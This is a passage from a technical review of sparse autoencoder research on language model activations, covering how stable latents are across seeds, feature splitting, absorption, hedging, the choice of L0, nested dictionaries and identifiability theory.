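Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data for GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As the data increased, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Training for longer therefore seems unlikely to remove seed dependence from TopK SAEs.

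As a control, they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability thus depends on structure that the language model learned in training, and an SAE trained on arbitrary activations would not show it.

### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents could be left out of the count if they contributed nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether they contribute by masking chosen latents, which means setting their activations to zero before the decoder computes the reconstruction. Because unstable latents are active on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency.

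Even so, masking the unstable latents reduced the explained variance only slightly, while masking a quarter as many stable latents reduced it much more. Putting the masked reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measuring next-token prediction gave the same pattern. Judging by automatic descriptions, many unstable latents respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

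These tests average over ordinary text, so they show that unstable latents matter little for typical predictions. A feature that matters only in unusual circumstances would also have little effect on the average, so this result would be less reassuring to someone who wants a complete list of features for safety.

A latent can also fail to reappear because the next run describes the same part of activation space with different directions. For example, suppose that one SAE has the three decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

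$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2)$$

The vectors in each set have length one and are at right angles to one another. No vector in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the second, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs share no latents, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their real SAEs. They took the r directions that best summarise the unstable decoder vectors of one SAE and computed how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable vectors lies along those directions. The share was nearly as large as for the second SAE's own r best directions. The unstable latents of different runs therefore lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual vectors don't match.

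This test is easier to pass than it may seem. The unstable vectors fill about 60% of the 768 available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of their squared length on average. Decoder vectors of all kinds also tend to point in the directions in which the activations vary most, which would itself produce some agreement between runs.

A classifier provides better evidence, because it has to distinguish unstable latents from the others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained one to recognise an unstable latent from its decoder vector alone. For latents that never reappeared, it reached an F1 score of about 0.73 (F1 combines the share of unstable latents that the classifier finds with the share of latents it flags that are unstable), and it scored almost the same on SAEs from other seeds. So unstable latents occupy a recognisable region of activation space that stays the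 same from run to run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to check that shared subspaces can cause instability. In a 32-dimensional space, they placed 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane, and trained TopK SAEs on sums of 8 features. The latents for the ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the features in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that shared subspaces are enough to cause instability but, as they acknowledge, it does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

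If someone pooled the latents of many runs and removed the duplicates, the count would rise with each new run. If the new latents only describe an old subspace with different directions, the increase is not evidence that the network has more features.

### Good reconstruction arrives before reproducible latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can have a low reconstruction error without having settled on its latents. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors, one per token, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared only if it met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. One of the SAE types they tested, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of the number on each input.

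| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference long before this. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's prediction ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activations, on a scale from 0 (activations set to zero) to 1 (activations unchanged). For Qwen3-8B, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were already within half a percentage point of the reference. Two dictionaries can evidently preserve the model's prediction ability almost equally well with hardly any strictly matched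 latents.

The latents at 5 million tokens were still related to those of the reference. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 67% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45. Most latents had a recognisable partner, but its direction was too different for the pair to count as shared. The result depends heavily on the threshold. On Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, 73% of BatchTopK latents would count as shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

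The improvement may come partly from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues state that they held the number of training steps fixed while changing the amount of data, but they also used each activation vector only once, in batches of 2,048. Under those conditions, 5 million vectors allow only a hundredth as many steps as 500 million.

The runs also probably began from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs printed from the ReLU SAEs have the same position in both dictionaries (latents 2782 and 1507), which is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents. If the starting weights were the same, the study shows the effect of data but not of the seed, and runs with independent seeds would presumably agree less. Some of the ReLU latents that already match at 5 million tokens may also do so because training had barely moved them.

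The Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE. Another group had matched latents between adjacent layers in that collection. Paulo and Belrose think the group's positive results probably depended on the SAEs' shared starting weights.

### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) drew a more optimistic conclusion from the early results. They argue in their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and choose their methods to improve it. Describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and much of it is wasted if the next run has different ones. Other researchers also can't easily replicate an explanation of a network's behaviour if it refers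 to latents they can't find. Many applications, such as removing a latent to remove a piece of knowledge from the model, already assume consistency without checking it.

They propose measuring similarity between runs by the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors under the best one-to-one pairing. They report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations and take this as evidence against Paulo and Belrose's pessimism. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a third of the latents could fall below a threshold of 0.7 even with an average of 0.80. The measure also ignores the encoder.

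There is a real disagreement about which SAEs are more consistent. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, of which 3 were active at a time, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. This is the reverse of what the studies of Pythia and GPT-2 found for agreement between seeds. The artificial test suits TopK unusually well, because the experimenters gave it the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. (They also attribute the 30% overlap on Llama to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose measured it with TopK.)

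Chance agreement is high in such a small space. The best of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with any given direction, and one-to-one pairing lowers this only somewhat. The standard SAE's 0.63 may therefore be little better than random. The experiment still supported the proposed measure, because agreement between seeds rose and fell with recovery of the true features and reached similar values. Song and colleagues also argue for TopK mathematically, using theorems about when a sparse decomposition is unique.

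Consistency is a weaker property than correctness. Always using the same seed would give perfect agreement, and a method with a strong bias could return the same wrong features every time. Agreement between independent runs rules out artefacts that depend on the starting weights. But if the network has a unique set of features, a method that finds it must be consistent, so the low overlaps count against existing SAEs as a way of listing that set.

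### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce instability is to change the settings. Lowering k makes TopK SAEs more stable, as the table for GPT-2 shows, and so does switching to ReLU, but both reduce the explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight in the reconstruction error to directions in which the activations vary little, reasoning that the ordinary error leaves the latents in those directions poorly determined. This reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

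**Ordered latents.** Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give each latent a fixed place in an order of importance. They build on Matryoshka SAEs, in which a few nested groups of latents, such as the first 128, must each reconstruct the activations without help from later latents. An ordered SAE can apply this requirement to every starting segment of the dictionary:

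$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:\ell}\rVert_2^2$$

Here x̂ with the subscript 1:ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents only, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. The first latents appear in almost every term of the sum, so training pushes the most useful directions into the first positions. Two runs that learn the same latents should therefore have them in the same order.

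Matching already ignores the order of latents, so training an SAE to order them raises stability only if it changes which directions the SAE learns. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, the positions of matched latents in different runs had a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early latents were more stable than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen group sizes. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs were less stable than the Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed slightly worse and took more computation to train.

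Wang and colleagues also encountered the problem of shared starting weights. When they trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections from the same seed, the order of the latents agreed almost perfectly, and the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.8. They suspect this happened because training hardly changes the later latents, and comparisons with the starting weights supported that explanation.

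Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, tie each decoder vector to reference points derived from the training data. Runs on the same data can share these reference points, so the random seed has less influence on the learned features. The constraint can worsen reconstruction because it may rule out the best direction for a decoder vector. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction, so they left it out of their comparison. It is unclear whether this reflects a limit of the method or of their attempt.

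**Pooled latents.** Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates and selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. They initialized a new SAE with these latents and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE initialized with the least recurrent latents did worse than one initialized with random weights and trained for just as long.

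The pooled SAE did about as well as an ordinary one on other tests. It was slightly better when a single latent was used to identify a known concept (0.673 against 0.656). It was slightly worse on a test of whether removing the latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected (0.090 against 0.107).

Training all the source SAEs takes the most compute, though a modest number was enough for stable latents to dominate the selection. Pooling favours stability by construction, since it selects latents because they recurred. During the brief final training, some selected latents drifted towards directions that recur less often. The ordinary training objective therefore seems to reward some unstable directions, and a dictionary that excludes them may omit part of what the network represents.

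**Better activations during training.** *Beyond SAEs* hypothesises that part of the inconsistency comes from the encoder's poor estimates of the activations. Training adjusts the decoder vectors to fit these estimates, which may make different runs diverge. The paper's proposed method, ConSDL, optimises the activations for each input before updating the dictionary. It gave substantially more consistent decoder vectors and activations than existing methods across several vision and language models and several dictionary sizes. However, it must solve a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector, while an SAE needs only one pass through its encoder.

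## Do larger dictionaries find new features or finer pieces of old ones?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (February 2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs approach a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of indivisible features. The disagreement between seeds already counts against uniqueness. Changing the dictionary size tests the other two properties. If a larger dictionary has latents for something a smaller one misses, the smaller one is incomplete. If the larger dictionary's latents are combinations of simpler directions, those latents are divisible.

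### Stitching

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 latents to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but by less with each doubling (0.50 for the first and 0.07 for the last). L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

A simplified calculation shows when stitching a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one should reduce the error. Suppose that the activation vector contains f times the direction d of the new latent, and that the smaller SAE approximates this part as well as it can with its nearest latent, whose direction has cosine c with d. The squared error is then f²(1 − c²). Adding the new latent makes the SAE represent the same part twice, which changes the squared error to f²c². The difference is

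$$f^2c^2 - f^2(1-c^2) = f^2(2c^2-1)$$

This is negative if c is below 1/√2 (about 0.71). So adding the latent helps if the smaller SAE captured less than half of the squared length of this part, and hurts if it captured more.

The calculation gives a reason for the threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask called somewhat arbitrary in the 2024 forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. It also suggests why the threshold for Gemma 2 was only 0.4. Several latents in the smaller SAE can together capture more than half of a direction even if none of them is close to it.

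Latents below the threshold are called novel latents, and those above it reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents of one SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time:

| Effect of adding the latent | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents supplied information missing from the smaller SAE. One is active on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs.

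The reconstruction group is less clear-cut, because almost a third of its latents also reduced the error. A cosine similarity above 0.7 shows that two latents overlap, but the new one may still add information.

Most of the novelty comes from the larger dictionary, though some latents might look novel only because the two SAEs came from different training runs. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold between SAEs of the same size, against 57% in the comparison above.

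Leask and colleagues also replaced latents in the smaller SAE with the matching reconstruction latents from the larger one. These swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. Most swaps raised the error slightly, but the paper also reports that swaps lower the error on average, presumably because a few large reductions outweigh many small rises.

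A larger dictionary therefore contains both new latents and reworked versions of old ones. In the comparison above, 43% were novel, and the post's overall figure is about 35%.

Bussmann and Leask also collected only the novel latents from SAEs of increasing size into a single dictionary and retrained its decoder. With 40,214 latents, this dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But it also had far more latents active per input, and any SAE reconstructs better if more of its latents can be active. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of about that size.

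### Splitting and composition

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one latent as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In GPT-2, the 768-latent SAE has a weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent SAE has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. According to the discussion below Bussmann and Leask's post, the weekday vector is close to the average of the vectors for the individual days.

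Splitting can add information, since a Monday latent is more specific than a weekday latent. This may be one reason some reconstruction latents reduced the error. A reader of the post suggested checking whether the narrower latents are active together, which requires only their activations. If they are, they may be axes of a shared subspace, and if they almost never are, they are alternatives, like the days of the week.

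Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones represent separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

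Suppose the six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Both dictionaries then reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly. With six latents, a blue square produces two activations of 1, so the sparsity term is 2λ. With nine, the "blue square" latent has the direction (blue + square)/√2 and an activation of √2, so the term is about 1.41λ. If the penalty counts active latents instead, it counts two with the six-latent dictionary and one with the nine-latent dictionary. Training therefore favours the nine combinations whenever the dictionary has room for them, even if the network computes colour and shape separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would favour 100 latents over 20.

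The "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it would count as a reconstruction latent. A latent that combined three features at right angles would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would fall below the threshold and wrongly count as novel. But adding such a latent would raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 latents labeled novel did that, so these mistakes must have been rare in this comparison.

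### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each decoder vector.

The best-known result is the decomposition of a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

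Leask and colleagues also tested the descriptions by giving a language model those of one latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. Across 1,000 latents, the model chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, a result that doesn't depend on descriptions. If all the vectors were random, the formula for the best chance cosine would give about 0.14 for 2,304 vectors in 768 dimensions, so four of them would explain at most about 8% of the variance. Training the meta-latents and the uneven spread of real decoder vectors would both raise this somewhat, but 55% still indicates a lot of shared structure.

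The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So many latents in the large dictionary are approximately sums of latents from a small one, though the unexplained 45% of the variance may include something specific to each.

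### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can also leave a general latent in place but make it inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four artificial features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 was active only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 had the direction of both features added together. As with the blue square, this reduces the penalty from 2λ for two active latents to 1.41λ for one.

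"A Is for Absorption" tests for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the first letters of words, since the correct answer is always known. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activation vectors, to find the direction that encodes each letter. In one SAE from the Gemma Scope collection, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead.

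The decoder vector of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing latent 1085 impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe direction out of latent 1085, removing what was left had little effect. The model evidently uses the same direction for "short" as for other words with S, although the SAE assigns it to a different latent.

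They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely. Splitting alone is less of a problem. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", and a researcher can easily find both. With absorption, someone who removed the "starts with S" latent would think the information was gone when it remained for some words. A deception latent with gaps like this would be an unreliable warning.

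Activations alone aren't enough to identify a gap, because "starts with S, except for short" is as good a description of when a latent is active as any other. The researchers needed to know each word's first letter to notice the gap.

### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that smaller ones have a different problem, called hedging. An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, because representing two features imperfectly can give a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly. Unlike absorption, hedging doesn't require one feature to imply the other.

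In the simplest case, the SAE has a single latent for two features of length one at right angles. Feature 1 is present in 25% of inputs. Feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, in 5% of inputs. If the latent's direction makes an angle θ with feature 1, and the offsets are zero, the reconstruction error is lowest when this average squared projection is highest:

$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

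The maximum is at about 13 degrees, where the component along feature 2 is 0.24 times the component along feature 1, close to the ratio of about a quarter in the trained SAE. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a pure one would be.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new latents learned, their decoder vectors should shift along the new latents' directions. As a control, the researchers trained a copy without the extra latents on the same tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present at 65,536.

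Stitching leaves the smaller SAE's latents unchanged, but in training, adding new latents changes the old ones too. This complicates the division into new and old latents.

### The wrong number of active latents

SAE researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice, accepting somewhat higher error in exchange for fewer active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too low distorts the whole dictionary. Their main test used 50 artificial features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered all 50. At 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected.

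At that setting, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the dictionary of true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Someone comparing the two at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. Better training wouldn't solve this, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it when they set L0 to 1.8.

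Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Mixing makes decoder vectors more similar, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors in the same dictionary. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were also best at predicting labelled properties of the text when L0 was roughly 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The average can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one.

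The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching experiments had an L0 of about 40. If that was too low for GPT-2, some of the shared structure found with the meta-SAE may come from this setting. The finding also casts doubt on lowering k to reduce seed dependence, since runs with different seeds could be learning the same mixtures of features.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs arrange latents in nested groups to address both splitting and absorption. Suppose an early group has a latent for female words but none for the name "Lily". The general latent then has to be active on "Lily", since the early group must reconstruct that token on its own. A "Lily" latent in a later group can add detail but can't replace the general latent on that token.

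*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had specific ones.

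On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their inner groups are small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* describes Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging. Changing the weights of the groups in the loss improves the balance, but both problems remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across runs or levels of sparsity.

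The experimenter also has to choose the sizes of the groups. When Bussmann and colleagues used three groups instead of five, the results were closer to those of an ordinary SAE. With ten groups, absorption fell slightly further, but the reconstructions preserved less of the model's ability to predict.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the SAE's encoder. The new encoder selects the latent that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats this on the remainder. On artificial data with a tree of general and specific features, this method preserved the tree structure better than existing SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

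### Do divisible latents rule out indivisible features?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a canonical set of features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. The meta-SAE results don't imply that networks have no indivisible features.

In the colour-and-shape example, the network has six indivisible features, but all nine latents of the larger dictionary are divisible. The penalty produces divisible latents because there are simpler features to combine. Decomposition is therefore evidence that some latents are the wrong units, but it does not show whether right units exist.

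The experimenters also chose the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could have assigned one to each decoder vector and reconstructed every vector perfectly with a single active meta-latent. "Einstein" would then not have split into parts. With 2,304, there was only one meta-latent for every 21 decoder vectors, so most vectors had to share meta-latents. The meta-SAE is also under the same pressure towards sparsity, so its meta-latents, such as "famous people", may themselves be combinations that could be split further.

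Decomposing one set of features into another would be more informative if the reverse were impossible. "Blue square" is a sum of "blue" and "square", but no sum of the nine combinations with positive weights gives "blue" alone, because every combination includes a shape. This asymmetry would give a reason to prefer the six simpler units without interpreting them. Training a meta-SAE on the large dictionary tests only whether its features can be built from a smaller set of units, not whether those units can be built from the features.

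How divisible the latents are also depends on how the SAE was trained. In a later comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors of BatchTopK SAEs, but 42% for Matryoshka SAEs on the same model. The shared structure increased with dictionary size for BatchTopK SAEs but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalises latents that the meta-SAE can reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the paper's measure of blending by 7.5% but made prediction slightly worse. The experimenter still chooses the size of the meta-dictionary, and that choice determines which latents count as divisible.

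*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a set of indivisible features, and predicts, among other things, that features found by small SAEs should persist in larger ones. The weekday latent that splits into days and the female-words latent that loses "Lily" seem to contradict this. However, the prediction applies only to dictionaries that describe the activations about as concisely as the indivisible features do. Simulations in the paper confirm that this condition matters, though it need not be met exactly. An L0 of 40 may be too low to meet it on GPT-2, in which case the weekday latent's disappearance would not refute the theory. A fair test would follow latents across dictionary sizes at several values of L0.

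## When does mathematics guarantee a unique set of features?

Dictionaries differ between seeds, sizes and values of L0, perhaps because the activations don't determine a single dictionary. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it up to the order and scale of its latents, neither of which affects the reconstruction. Giving decoder vectors length one fixes their scale except for sign, and most SAEs also fix the sign because their latent activations are never negative.

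*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. After their features are matched, their decoder vectors and activations must agree closely. Researchers can test this by retraining, without knowing the true features.

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether an activation vector has only one sparse code (a short list of active latents with their activations) in a known dictionary. The second is whether the data allow only one dictionary.

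### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose that an activation vector has two exact codes, f and f′, each with at most m active latents. If D is the matrix of decoder vectors, then Df = Df′, so D(f − f′) = 0. The difference f − f′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. So at most 2m decoder vectors, with suitable weights, add up to zero, which makes them linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. Two such codes are therefore impossible if

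$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m$$

Wang and colleagues discuss this condition for SAEs, and *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* uses an equivalent one in biology.

The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3, since any two of its vectors are linearly independent but the three together are not. The condition therefore guarantees unique codes only for m = 1. With one active latent, the only code for (3, 4) is 5 times (0.6, 0.8). With two allowed, 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1) is also a code.

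Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so a simpler condition uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different decoder vectors:

$$m < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

The dot products of any p unit vectors form a p-by-p matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 and whose other entries are at most μ in size. If (p − 1)μ is below 1, each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the sizes of the others in its row. This makes the matrix invertible, so the p vectors are independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the condition follows. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent form μ < 1/(2m − 1) and cites a 2003 paper by Donoho and Elad.

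At a coherence of 0.1, m must be below 5.5, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for at most 5 active latents. Some dictionaries fail at 6. In ten dimensions, the unit vectors from the centre of a regular simplex (the analogue of a triangle) to its 11 corners have pairwise cosines of −0.1 and add up to zero. Reversing six of them keeps the coherence at 0.1 and makes their sum equal to the sum of the other five. That sum is an activation vector with two exact codes, one with five active latents and one with six. Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(m − 1) < 1, which would allow up to 10 active latents here, but it ensures only that the active vectors are linearly independent, which isn't enough for a unique code.

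SAEs usually have far more active latents than this. Bhalla and colleagues use 64, 128 or 256, and Nelson and colleagues use 40, with 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions. No dictionary of that size can have a coherence below about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents, even if the dictionary is perfectly spaced. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.19, which reduces the limit to two or three. If the dictionary contains both "blue" and "blue square", with a cosine of 0.71, the guarantee covers only one active latent.

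Codes can still be unique where the guarantee fails, because coherence depends only on the worst pair. Almost any random dictionary in 768 dimensions has a spark of 769, which is enough for exact codes with up to 384 active latents. But SAEs don't reconstruct exactly, and many different codes may be almost equally good. Ruling this out takes a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

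$$(1-\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2 \le \lVert Df\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2$$

If this holds for every f with at most 2m nonzero entries and some δ below 1, then two codes with reconstruction errors of at most ε differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). Checking this condition directly is infeasible because it covers every combination of 2m latents.

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow different activations to give the same reconstruction error. Their construction puts two pairs of vectors in one plane, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) together with (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation vector (3, 3) is the sum of the first pair with each vector multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the second pair with each multiplied by √5. Both codes have two active latents and no error, so they are equally good under a TopK SAE's objective. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second code, whose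 activations add up to about 4.5 instead of 6.

The construction is artificial because all the decoder vectors lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents, but it shows that dictionaries can match even when activations don't. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero error must satisfy the spark condition. That result relies on the encoder recovering codes from the decoder's output, which zero error on the data alone would not ensure.

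### What the data must contain

Even if every code is unique once the dictionary is known, the data may not determine the dictionary. The data can determine it when, for example, three features have independent directions in a three-dimensional space and exactly two are active at a time. Samples with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane through the origin, and samples with features 1 and 3 active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The other two directions can be found in the same way.

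Any two samples lie in some plane through the origin, so a third sample in the same plane is needed to show that the plane is not a coincidence. The simplest general version of this argument requires the true dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and every combination of m features to occur in at least m + 1 samples. The activations must also vary enough to avoid accidental alignments. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations, far more than any real dataset could contain.

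Theorems that need fewer samples make stronger assumptions about how the data are generated. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that much of this literature assumes a particular data-generating process and gives conditions for recovering the true features. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations fit such a process.

If samples are spread evenly over all directions in a plane, even unlimited data would not determine a unique pair of axes. An SAE with the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites can reconstruct every sample with at most two active latents. Rotating all four vectors by the same angle changes neither the error nor the average sparsity term, because the samples are distributed the same way in every direction.

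The result is different if only one feature is active at a time, because all the samples then lie on the axes. With its features rotated by 45 degrees, the SAE still reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly, but it needs two activations of 0.71 instead of one activation of 1. The sparsity term rises from λ to 1.41λ, so training favours the original axes.

**Co-occurrence.** Suppose two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) always occur together in the ratio 3 to 4. One feature along (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier three-latent example, would reconstruct the samples equally well, and so would two features along (1, 3) and (2, 1), which add up to (3, 4). An L1 penalty favours the single latent, which is wrong if the network computes with two features. If the ratio varies, the samples fill part of the plane, but any pair of directions that covers that part still reconstructs them equally well.

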